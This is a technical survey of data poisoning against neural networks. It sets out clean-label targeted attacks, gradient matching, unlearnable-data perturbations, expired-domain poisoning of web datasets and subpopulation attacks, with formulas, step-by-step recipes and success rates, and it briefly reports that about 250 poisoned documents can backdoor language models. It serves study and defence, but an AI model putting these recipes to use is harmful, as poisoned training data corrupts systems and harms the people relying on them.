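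Attackers who control only a few images can also avoid differentiating through training if they want a particular error instead of a general loss of accuracy. In gradient matching, for example, they choose poison images whose parameter gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would produce the error.

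## Poisoning deep networks with correctly labelled examples

Targeted clean-label poisoning makes a network misclassify one chosen test image that the attacker never alters. For example, an attacker might want a luggage scanner to classify one dangerous suitcase as safe. The attacker slightly changes some training pictures of safe luggage, which reviewers still correctly label "safe". The trained network classifies almost all other luggage as it would have without the poisoning, so measuring its test accuracy does not reveal the attack.

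This would be easy with false labels, because the attacker could add a picture of the suitcase labelled "safe" and the network would memorise it. When the labels must be correct, the difficulty depends mainly on how much of the network the victim trains on the poisoned data.

### Colliding with the target inside a fixed network

The last layer of an image network is a linear classifier. The earlier layers form a feature extractor, φ, which turns each image into a list of numbers called its representation. Developers with few images often take an extractor that someone else trained, freeze its weights and train only a new last layer. This form of transfer learning suits attackers because they can often download the same extractor.

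Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced an attack on such systems called feature collision. The attacker picks a target image t, such as a fish, and a base image b from the class they want the network to predict, such as a dog. They then search for a poison image p that looks like the dog but has nearly the same representation as the fish:

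minimise ‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

A larger β keeps the poison closer to the original dog. The search alternates between a gradient step that brings the representations closer together and a small step back towards b. It resembles the search for an adversarial input, except that the attacker aims for a representation instead of a class.

Suppose an extractor outputs a single number, the sum of 3,072 colour values, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1. It outputs 0 for the dog image and 10 for the fish image. With β = 1, the best poison differs from the dog image by 0.032, or about 8/255, in every colour value, and the extractor outputs 9.7 for it. A person still sees a dog, but the last layer receives almost the same input as it does for the fish.

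The victim trains the last layer to classify the poison as a dog, and the target fish usually gets the same label because its representation is so close to the poison's. If the extractor produced only one number per image, the layer would have to misclassify many other fish too. Real extractors produce many more, so the layer can avoid most of those errors. In the main experiment, the extractor produced 2,048 numbers per image and the victim had only 1,801 training images, including the poison, so the last layer could fit all of them by tilting its decision boundary. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets with one poison image each, while accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. An earlier attack based on influence functions had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Shafahi and colleagues don't expect a 100% success rate in transfer learning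 generally, because the last layer can't always fit every training image.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision depends on knowing the victim's extractor, since two images with matching representations in one extractor may have different ones in another. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), Zhu and colleagues addressed this with Convex Polytope, an attack that uses several poisons. The attacker alters the poisons so that the target's representation is a weighted average of theirs, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Because the last layer is linear, the target's logits are the same weighted average of the poisons' logits. If the layer assigns every poison to the attacker's class, it must assign the target to that class too.

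Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that this search has no reason to continue once the target is just inside the region between the poisons. A slightly different extractor can then leave the target outside. Their attack fixes all the weights at 1/k for k poisons, which puts the target at the centre:

minimise the sum over surrogates of ‖φ(t) − (φ(p₁) + … + φ(pₖ))/k‖² / ‖φ(t)‖²

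Each poison must also stay within the perturbation budget around its base image.

The centre is safer because the attack doesn't depend heavily on any one poison. Suppose the last layer gives the attacker's class a lead of 2 over the true class on four poisons, but a lead of −1 on a fifth, which training failed to fit. At the centre, where the weights are equal, its lead on the target is (4 × 2 − 1)/5 = 1.4, so the attack works. If the fifth poison had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, the lead would be −0.4 and the attack would fail.

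Aghakhani and colleagues used 18 surrogate feature extractors to craft poisons that would make a victim's classifier label CIFAR-10 frogs as ships. The victim trained a last layer on 500 images, and the attacker could change each colour value in the poisons by up to 0.1. A shortened version of the attack succeeded 28% of the time with three poisons, 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten, averaged over eight victim extractors. With five poisons, the success rate was still 33% when the limit on colour changes was 0.03, but only 4.5% when the limit was 0.01. Fixing the weights also made the full attack about 21 times faster than Convex Polytope.

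In those tests, the attacker trained the surrogates on the same images as the victim's extractor. When the two training sets did not overlap, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and Bullseye Polytope had hardly any advantage.

Aiming at a single image is also inadequate when the attacker's target is a physical object, which may be photographed from any side. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore aimed the poisons at the average representation of five photographs of a car, rather than at that of a single photograph. This raised the success rate on photographs from other angles by over 16 percentage points, to about 50%, without adding more poisons.

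### When the victim retrains every layer

If the victim trains all the layers, the feature extractor can change in response to the poison. Shafahi and colleagues tried to get an image of an aeroplane classified as a frog by adding one poisoned frog image to the training data, but the attack failed. Training changed the earlier layers so that the poison's representation moved back among those of the other frogs, while the aeroplane's stayed among those of the other aeroplanes.

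The attack worked more often with 50 poisons made from different base images, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target at 30% opacity. The overlay gives the poisons features in common with the target, so the network can't easily learn to separate them. With these poisons, the network classified target birds as dogs about 60% of the time. For aeroplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% when the targets were randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% when they were the aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

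In these tests, the victim retrained an already trained network for only ten passes through the data. The network was also small, with an accuracy of 74.5%. Training from scratch, with random initial weights, is harder to attack because the attacker doesn't know any of the representations in advance.

### Matching the gradient of a mislabelled target

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, designed an attack on training from scratch. It starts from the forbidden shortcut of adding the target with a false label. That example would change the weights through its parameter gradient, g_adv, which is the gradient of the loss for the target and the attacker's chosen class. The attacker can't add the example but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined parameter gradient, g_poison, points in the same direction. The attacker minimises

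B = 1 − (g_adv · g_poison) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. It ignores their lengths, which vary so much during training that the attacker could not match them throughout.

The victim then does the rest by training normally. A training step changes the weights by −αg, where α is the step size and g is the gradient of the whole training loss. For small steps, this changes the attacker's loss by approximately

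−α (g_adv · g)

If g and g_adv point in broadly the same direction, each step that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's.

For example, take a network with two weights and g_adv = (3, 4). The poisons make up 1% of the data and have an average gradient of (2, 1), whose cosine with g_adv is 0.89. They contribute (0.02, 0.01) to the training gradient. Suppose the clean images contribute (−0.01, −0.005), because the network already fits most of them. With a step size of 0.1, a step on the clean images alone would raise the attacker's loss by 0.005, but adding the poisons makes the step lower it by 0.005. A small share of poison can therefore determine the direction of the update when the gradients from the clean images are small or mostly cancel out.

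Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss falls at every step if the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned throughout training. The attacker can't guarantee the second condition, because they align the gradients at only one set of weights:

1. Take a network trained on clean data and choose some training images from the class that the target should be mistaken for.
2. Add a random perturbation to each image, within the budget.
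3. Shift, crop or flip the images at random, as the victim is likely to do in training, and compute B.
4. Differentiate B with respect to the pixels, take a small step that lowers it and project back into the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 steps, from eight random starts, and keep the poisons with the lowest B.

The alignment carried over fairly well to other weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, the average cosine between the training gradient and g_adv stayed positive throughout training, whereas with clean data it became negative after the first phase.

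Like the hypergradient, step 4 uses mixed second derivatives, but it doesn't require an inverse Hessian or a simulated training run. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in less than four hours on a graphics processor. They estimated that MetaPoison, a 2020 attack that unrolls a few training steps on 24 networks, would take over 500 days.

They tested the attack on ten targets per experiment and trained eight new networks for each. The results below are for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a budget of 16/255.

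| Attack | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient matching | 90% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 1.25% |

On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8/255 gave the attack an 80% success rate against a ResNet-18. The random shifts and flips in step 3 made the attack much more effective against victims that also used them. Without them, the attack succeeded every time if the victim didn't use them either, but only 32.5% of the time if the victim did. Including them raised the 32.5% to 91%.

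Geiping and colleagues also uploaded poisoned ImageNet data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a network of undisclosed design. With 0.1% of the images altered by up to 32/255, the attacker's class became the top prediction in one run out of five and was among the top five in all of them. They tested only one target, and the larger budget makes the changes easier to see.

### How much the test setting matters

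Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced several attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one detail at a time. Feature collision initially succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%. When the victim used a standard training method with random crops and flips, these rates fell to 51% and 19%. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time if the target image was mirrored, and both attacks fell below 20% against networks of a different design. Some supposedly clean poisons were so distorted that a reviewer would probably have noticed.

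They also found that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. With the poisoned share held at 1%, success rates changed with the size of the dataset, but in no consistent direction.

To compare the attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark with randomly chosen targets and a perturbation budget of 8/255. In its transfer-learning tests, the victim freezes the feature extractor and trains only the last layer. The attacker either has access to that extractor or uses a different one.

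| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unknown extractor | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
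| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% | Not tested | Not tested | 32% |

TinyImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 25 of 2,500 images in transfer learning and 500 of 50,000 when the victim trained from scratch. Bullseye Polytope's lead over gradient matching in the last column could be due to chance, because those tests had only 25 trials.

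In the benchmark, Bullseye Polytope almost always worked when the attacker knew the extractor and rarely worked otherwise. Gradient matching also depends on the network's design. Geiping and colleagues made poisons with a ResNet-18 under the benchmark's CIFAR-10 rules, and these succeeded 45% of the time against the same design but only 8% against a VGG11. Using a mixture of designs to make the poisons raised the success rate against the VGG11 to 35%.

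### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Rates were higher in recent tests where the attacker knew the network's design. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested three attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and no defence. The attacker knew the fixed extractor in the first two cases and only the design and training procedure in the third. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Perturbation budget | Feature collision, fixed extractor | Bullseye Polytope, fixed extractor | Gradient matching, from scratch |
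| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 15% | 100% | 75% |
| 16/255 | 25% | 100% | 95% |
| 22/255 | 35% | 95% | 100% |

Gradient matching reached 75% at the smallest budget, well above the 45% that Geiping and colleagues reported for the same design. Differences in training may explain the gap, since the benchmark had shown that these attacks are sensitive to such details.

Success also varies widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. With 1% poison, the average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in every run for 59% of the image-class pairs, but in fewer than 40% of runs for another 17%.

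Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how consistently the networks classified each image correctly during training. From this they could often predict which images would be easy to attack. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified images and 94% of the time on the 50 least. A network's confidence at the end of training was a much worse guide. In one comparison, the more vulnerable images had slightly higher final confidence than the resistant ones.

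The differences became clearer with less poison. Altering 1% of the training images made the attack work on nearly all the dog pictures. With 0.1%, or 50 altered images, it succeeded 66% of the time on the least consistently classified dogs and 26% on the most consistent ones. On TinyImageNet, however, consistency did not reliably predict success. Xu and colleagues blame this on the small number of training images per class, which makes the record of training noisy.

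The cat and dog classes were generally easier to attack than other classes and had lower accuracy without an attack. Cats were also the weakest class in many tests of adversarial inputs, so the same classes may be vulnerable to both poisoning and adversarial inputs.

Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets, since the average success rate makes attacks seem more powerful than they are. This is appropriate if the attacker needs one particular image misclassified. But an attacker who can use any of several images can pick an easy one, and then the average understates the risk.

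### Adversarial inputs as training data

Fowl and colleagues proposed in 2021 using adversarial inputs as poison. They took a trained network with fixed weights, used projected gradient descent to find the perturbation that most increased the loss on each training image, and kept the original labels. A network trained on the perturbed images does badly on ordinary ones. The attack lowers overall accuracy and needs no particular target.

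The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues identified may explain why this poisoning works. An image of a dog that has been adversarially perturbed towards "cat" keeps its correct label, "dog". A network trained on such images can learn that faint cat patterns indicate a dog, which makes it misclassify real cats.

Error-minimising perturbations, from Huang and colleagues, lower the loss on each training image instead of raising it:

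minimise over θ: [ minimum of L(x + δ, y; θ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Adversarial training has the same form but with a maximum inside the brackets. Such "unlearnable" data is usually meant to be protective. People who publish photographs can perturb them to discourage others from training networks on them without permission.

An owner rarely knows which network somebody else will train. Neural tangent generalization attacks, introduced by Yuan and Wu, address this using the theory of extremely wide networks. The theory's main quantity is the neural tangent kernel:

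K(x, x′) = average over random initial weights of ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f is the network's output and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. A training step on x′ changes the output for x in proportion to this product, so the kernel measures how much the network learns about one image from another. Gradient matching uses a closely related product. For a very wide network, the kernel gives a formula for the average output after any amount of training. The owner can therefore use gradients to choose perturbations that raise the loss on clean images, without training a network each time.

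*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reviews this method and compares it with seven alternatives by perturbing all the CIFAR-10 training images. The table shows some of the results. A low test accuracy means that the protection worked.

| Perturbation | Test accuracy, ordinary training (ResNet-50) | Test accuracy, adversarial training (VGG-19) | Training images that logistic regression could fit |
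| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not given | About 85% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial inputs | 76.6% | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Autoregressive | 58.0% | 79.9% | 48.8% |
| Neural tangent | 55.3% | 83.4% | 99.8% |
| Robust error-minimising | 52.9% | 51.1% | 77.8% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 32.2% | 12.2% | 100% |
| Error-minimising | 30.8% | 72.4% | 100% |

The neural tangent method gave only moderate protection. The ranking of methods also depends on the setting. Adversarial inputs did worst here, but Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite one earlier study in which adversarial inputs outperformed the neural tangent method and another in which they did not.

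The last column helps explain why unlearnable data works. Logistic regression can normally fit less than half of the CIFAR-10 training images, but several of these perturbations let it fit nearly all of them. These perturbations act as a simple tag for each class, which test images lack. Autoregressive perturbations are an exception, since they lower test accuracy without making the images easier for logistic regression to fit.

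Someone who suspects a tag can often remove it. Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 undid most of the protection from the neural tangent method, because such training discourages a network from relying on faint patterns. Converting the images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs also weakens many of these methods. The one-pixel shortcut still worked against adversarial training, probably because it changes one pixel a lot instead of many pixels slightly.

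This kind of protection also depends on altering nearly all of the relevant data. If a fifth of the images have no tag, the network must learn something about the objects to fit those images, and it should do about as well as one trained on that fifth alone. Liao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although the networks differed: poisoning 3% of the data did far less damage than perturbing every image. An owner who perturbs only their own photographs in a large collection therefore can't expect to spoil the whole network. But if those photographs are the only examples of one class or person, the network may learn little about that class or person.

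### Whether attackers can reach the training data

All these attacks require the altered images to end up in a training set. Shafahi and colleagues suggest leaving them on the web for a data-collecting program to find or, for a spam filter, sending emails to people in the organisation that trains it. Attackers can't be sure that a given program will pick up their files.

Carlini and colleagues found a more reliable way to poison training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. Some datasets are lists of web addresses from which users download the images. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, which an attacker can buy and use to serve different images. According to Han and colleagues, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

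That is far more images than gradient matching altered in ImageNet, but a fifth of the smallest share for which Geiping and colleagues reported success. Neither the number nor the percentage of poisons reliably predicts success across datasets, so it isn't clear whether a targeted clean-label attack would work at that scale. For language models, the number of poisons may matter more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

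## Poisoning one subpopulation

An attacker may want a classifier to fail on a whole kind of input, such as every X-ray from one age group, rather than on one chosen image. Most of those inputs don't exist yet when the attacker prepares the poison. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the subpopulation attack for this purpose. The attack is meant to raise the error rate throughout a subgroup while leaving it unchanged on all other inputs. It becomes a targeted attack when the subgroup is a single input and an attack on overall accuracy when the subgroup is the whole population.

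### The attacker's knowledge and the two kinds of damage

The attacker can add training examples but can't change or remove existing ones, and doesn't alter inputs at test time. They don't know the victim's training data or trained weights, but they have an auxiliary dataset from the same source and enough computing power to train a similar network. They also know the loss function and, in most of the experiments, the network's design. To simulate this on CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues gave 25,000 of the training images to the victim and the other 25,000 to the attacker.

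The attacker defines the subgroup with a filter function F, which returns 1 for inputs in the subgroup and 0 for all others. The two measures of success compare a classifier trained with the poison to one trained without it:

target damage = P(poisoned classifier is wrong | F(x) = 1) − P(clean classifier is wrong | F(x) = 1)

collateral damage = P(poisoned classifier is wrong | F(x) = 0) − P(clean classifier is wrong | F(x) = 0)

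Researchers estimate target damage and collateral damage on test data that the attacker has not used. A good attack causes high target damage and low collateral damage with few poison points.

Low collateral damage can still mean many errors, because most inputs lie outside the subgroup. In the earlier example, the subgroup made up 1% of the data, and poisoning raised its error rate by 50 points while the rate on other inputs stayed at 5%. If the rate on other inputs rose to 6% instead, the collateral damage would be 1 point, but among 10,000 inputs the attack would cause 50 extra errors inside the subgroup and 99 outside it.

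### Choosing the subgroup by annotation or by clustering

The choice of subgroup matters as much as the choice of poison. If the network can't separate the subgroup from similar inputs, the poison will also change its decisions on those inputs.

In one method, called FeatureMatch, the attacker picks a combination of annotated characteristics, such as race, sex and level of education, and the filter returns 1 for everyone who matches it. The characteristics don't have to be inputs to the classifier. In the UTKFace collection of face photographs, for example, the attacker can use the race and age labels even though the network receives only pixels.

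The other method, ClusterMatch, finds groups that a network already treats as similar:

1. Train a network on the auxiliary data.
2. Run each auxiliary example through it and record the representation at a late layer.
3. Reduce each representation to a few numbers (10 in the CIFAR-10 tests) with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
4. Divide the examples into 100 clusters with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearest of 100 centres.
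5. Choose one cluster. The filter returns 1 for any input whose representation is closest to that cluster's centre.

On CIFAR-10, the average target damage for the five worst-hit clusters was 32.7% when clusters were based on a small network's last layer, compared with 18.7% when they were based on raw pixels. Using 50, 200 or 400 clusters instead of 100 made little difference. Some clusters roughly matched categories that a person would recognise, such as a UTKFace cluster that consisted mostly of older white men.

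### Flipping labels at a rate relative to the subgroup

The simplest poison is a set of ordinary examples with a false label. If the subgroup has m members in the training data, the attacker takes αm examples from the same subgroup in the auxiliary data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. The poisoning rate α is a fraction of the subgroup's size. At α = 1, an attacker targeting a subgroup of 150 images in a training set of 25,000 adds 150 poison images, equal to 0.6% of the original training set.

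This attack needs no gradients once the attacker has chosen the subgroup, so it also works on text and tabular data. It works because fitting the poison points changes the network's decisions on nearby inputs. The poison images look normal, but a person who checked their labels could see that the labels were wrong.

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, UTKFace, IMDB film reviews and the UCI Adult census data. The task was to predict sex on UTKFace and whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year on UCI Adult. The table shows target damage for clusters, in percentage points.

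| Data and network | Accuracy without poison | Five worst clusters, α = 0.5 | Five worst, α = 1 | Five worst, α = 2 | Worst cluster, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.3% | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers trained | 86.3% | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer trained | 84.6% | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 55.6 |
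| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers trained | 96.3% | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| IMDB, BERT, last block and classifier trained | 88.9% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 20.3 |
| IMDB, BERT, all blocks trained | 91.3% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| UCI Adult, small network | 83.7% | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 66.7 |

Other developers had already trained VGG-16 and BERT on large collections of images and text. Target damage in the worst CIFAR-10 cluster had already reached 73.8 points at α = 1. That took about 144 poison images, based on the average cluster size in the paper's table of results, though the introduction gives 126. Both numbers are well under 1% of the training set.

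These figures describe the most vulnerable clusters, not typical ones. Jagielski and colleagues selected the worst clusters by measured damage on the test set, which favours clusters whose measured damage was high by chance. UTKFace averaged only about 60 test images per cluster, so chance could matter a good deal. A real attacker would also have to predict from the auxiliary data which clusters would suffer most.

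At α = 1, the average collateral damage for attacks on the five worst clusters was 1.3 points for the large CIFAR-10 network and 2.9 points for the large UTKFace network. Each of the CIFAR-10 clusters contained about 0.7% of the training data on average. If their share of the test data was similar, an attack caused nearly three extra errors outside the cluster for each one inside it. Some of the collateral damage may be normal variation between training runs, since it was slightly negative for one IMDB network.

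The attacks were much weaker when the attacker didn't know the network's design. When Jagielski and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to choose CIFAR-10 clusters for an attack on a network of a different design, the five worst-affected clusters lost about 16 points of accuracy at every poisoning rate, compared with about 62 points at α = 1 when the designs matched. Adding more poison did not help, perhaps because the victim's network did not separate these clusters into distinct groups.

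An attacker who controls the training system can be more precise. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), such an attacker flips the labels of one cluster only during the last two passes through the data. Collateral damage was at most 0.7%. The attack also worked on ViT-Base, a Vision Transformer, which is evidence that newer networks remain vulnerable, but few attackers have this much control over training.

### Attacks on annotated groups

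Annotated groups were harder to attack than clusters. On UTKFace, with only the last layer trained and α = 2, the five worst groups defined by race and age lost an average of 19.2 points, compared with 33.5 for the five worst clusters. On UCI Adult, the figures were 19.5 and 36.7.

Individual groups could still lose a lot of accuracy. In UCI Adult, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2, so their error rate nearly tripled. In UTKFace, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band fell from 100% to 60%, while white people aged 30 to 45 lost 15.2 points. The worst-affected UTKFace group lost exactly 40 points at all three poisoning rates, which suggests that the test set had very few members of that group.

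The UTKFace network never received race or age as an input. The attack could still target groups defined by race and age because the network, while learning to predict sex, had learned visual features related to these attributes.

### Replacing the Hessian with the identity

For images, the attacker can also improve the flipped examples by changing their pixels in the direction given by the hypergradient, −v · H⁻¹ · M, where v is now the parameter gradient of the loss on the subgroup with its correct labels. Besides influence functions, Jagielski and colleagues tried gradient optimisation, which takes much less computation because it replaces the Hessian H with the identity matrix. The direction is then −v · M, where M still measures how changing the poison point changes its loss gradient with respect to the weights.

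This is equivalent to assuming that the poisoned network is one gradient step away from the clean one. If the poison's parameter gradient is g and its share of the step changes the weights by −cg, the subgroup's loss changes by about −c(v · g). The attacker therefore starts with flipped examples and takes 50 gradient steps to minimize v · g. Gradient matching uses a similar one-step argument, but it keeps the labels correct and the changes to the images small. This attack only requires the pixels to stay within their valid range.

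The shortcut ignores how strongly the other training data constrain each weight. Suppose a network has two weights with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, v is (1, 1), and two poison features each affect a different weight with equal strength. The full formula gives derivatives of 0.1 and 10, so the second feature matters 100 times as much. With the identity, both derivatives are 1, so the attacker spends as much effort on the nearly useless first feature as on the second.

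Jagielski and colleagues compared the methods on ten UTKFace clusters. The table gives the average target damage in percentage points.

| Layers trained | Method | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer only | Label flipping | 3.2 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| Last layer only | Gradient optimisation | 4.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| Last layer only | Influence functions | 23.8 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
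| All layers | Label flipping | 13.4 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| All layers | Gradient optimisation | 13.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

When the victim trained only the last layer, gradient optimisation took about 40 seconds per attack and influence functions took 5.4 hours. Part of the difference is that influence functions ran for 250 steps instead of 50, but they were also roughly 100 times slower per step. Influence functions did far more damage, plausibly because training only the last layer with an L2 penalty is a convex problem, where the Hessian is reliable.

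When the victim trained all 134 million weights, gradient optimisation did worse than label flipping, and influence functions would have taken more than a day per attack. Jagielski and colleagues attribute gradient optimisation's poor result to the known fragility of influence functions in deep networks. The optimised images may also have become so unlike the cluster's real members that the network could learn to treat them separately.

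### Choosing targets from one cluster

Clustering can also help an attacker who wants errors on a fixed list of images. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 30 CIFAR-10 test images at a time, all from the same class, with 500 poison images. On average, the network misclassified 7.2% of the targets when they were chosen at random and 13.4% when they all came from one cluster. The results varied widely, and the most successful of the 24 attacks on clustered images caused errors on 95% of its targets.

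The clustered images are easier to attack together because their parameter gradients are likely to be similar, so poison that matches the gradient for one target also nearly matches the gradient for another. If the gradients for two targets point in nearly opposite directions, poison that helps the attack on one target hinders the attack on the other.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, used gradient matching to attack unseen members of a subgroup with correctly labelled poisoned images. They argue that matching only the gradient's direction is not enough. A correctly labelled image usually has a small parameter gradient because the network already fits it, so it may change the weights too little even if its gradient points the right way. Their method minimises the cosine distance between the poison and target gradients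 multiplied by their squared Euclidean distance, which makes the poison gradient larger as well as better aligned.

In one test, the attacker altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255. The subgroup was a single bird species, and the attacker had 20 photographs of it. The table shows success rates on other photographs of that species.

| Network | Direction only | Direction and length |
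| --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 14.5% | 50.7% |
| VGG11 | 47.5% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 59.9% | 71.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 37.5% | 65.3% |

A subpopulation attack therefore does not need false labels. However, the bird photographs came from a separate collection, so the victim's training data included no clean photographs from it to counteract the poison. A subgroup that is well represented in the training data would probably be harder to attack this way.

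### A proof that some learners can't be defended

Jagielski and colleagues prove that no algorithm can protect a certain type of learner from subpopulation attacks. They assume that the data fall into k non-overlapping groups and that the learner has access to each input's group. There are two possible labels, and the learner assigns one to each whole group. The learner is locally dependent, meaning that it uses only a group's own training examples to choose that group's label. It chooses the more common label because that gives the fewest errors.

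The theorem states that for any training set of n examples, an attacker can add at most n/k poison points and leave the learner with less than a 50% chance of returning the same classifier as before. The proof has three steps:

1. The smallest group contains at most n/k examples, because k groups that all had more would add up to more than n.
2. The attacker copies every example in that group and flips the label of each copy.
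3. The group now has equal numbers of both labels. The learner would see the same data if the false labels had been the true ones and the true labels the false ones, so it can't know which to trust.

Strictly, this produces a tie, and one more poison point breaks it in the attacker's favour. With 1,000 examples in ten groups of 100, for example, 101 poison points are certain to reverse one group's label. The attacker needs fewer if the group's labels are already mixed. If a group has 60 positive and 40 negative examples, 21 more negatives are enough.

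When the groups differ in size, the attack can use far fewer poison points. If the rarest group makes up a share γ of the population, fewer than 2γn poison points are enough with high probability. The paper gives this probability as at least 1 − exp(−γn/2), but the standard form of the inequality it uses gives 1 − exp(−γn/3). In the paper's example, with n = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, the standard form lowers the guarantee for 20 poison points from 99.3% to 96.4%. Calculating the probability directly from the binomial distribution gives about 99.8%, so the paper's conclusion holds in that case.

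In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) extend the argument from the smallest group to any group and define degrees of locality. A learner is δ-local if its predictions for any training example differ in distribution by at most δ from its predictions for that example's group as a whole. Their proof covers only δ = 0, where the learner treats all members of a group alike, but they expect learners with a small δ to be vulnerable for the same reason.

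### How local real classifiers are

The theorem applies to a neural network only if the network behaves like a separate majority vote for each group. Earlier theoretical work showed that nearest-neighbour classifiers and some very wide networks behave roughly like this. At α = 2, false labels outnumber true ones two to one, so a classifier that behaved exactly this way would misclassify every member of the poisoned subgroup. But in the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, no subgroup's accuracy fell to zero even at that ratio.

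Poisoning one group's data can also harm similar groups. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) poisoned networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays by relabelling sick patients in one demographic group as "no finding". When they targeted patients aged 60 to 80, the network also missed more cases among patients aged 40 to 60. The two groups' X-rays probably look too similar for the network to apply a separate rule to each.

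A network can't make group-specific decisions if its inputs contain no information about the group. In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), researchers removed demographic information from the numerical representations of CT scans, flipped up to 100% of the cancer labels for one sex, and trained a classifier to predict lung cancer. The equalized odds difference between the sexes never exceeded 0.046, but it grew with the poisoning rate when the researchers left the representations unchanged. A small gap doesn't mean the poison was harmless, because its effect may have spread to both sexes.

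The theorem also assumes no person inspects the data. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a carefully annotated validation set could reveal an attack in progress if its annotations cover the group under attack. The proof therefore rules out a purely automatic defence for fully local learners, but not protection in general.

### Why some subgroups need more poison

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for properties that predict how hard a subgroup is to attack. They used linear support vector machines and measured difficulty as the number of poison points needed to make the classifier misclassify half the subgroup, divided by the number of clean training examples. They first found a target classifier that misclassifies the subgroup, then generated poison points that pull training towards that classifier,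 rather than flipping labels at random.

The best predictor of attack difficulty was the difference in loss on the clean data between the original classifier and the best target classifier found. If this difference is small, the attacker can move the boundary without making many other clean examples harder to fit. The subgroup's size and the original classifier's accuracy and loss on it were not strongly correlated with difficulty.

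Suppose two subgroups each contain 20 correctly classified points. One is at the edge of its class, where a straight boundary can cut it off while misclassifying only two other points. The other lies behind 60 points of its own class, so any straight boundary that misclassifies it also misclassifies those 60. The target classifier for the first subgroup therefore makes 22 errors on the clean data, and the one for the second makes 80. Although both subgroups have the same size and accuracy, the second is harder to attack because the poisoned points must counteract many more clean examples.

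The number of poison points an attack needs also depends heavily on the choice of target classifier. For the same subgroup in one synthetic dataset, the attack needed 87 poison points when the target had a low loss on the clean data and 647 when the target had a higher loss. Most of the poison points for the higher-loss target produced changes that the attacker didn't need.

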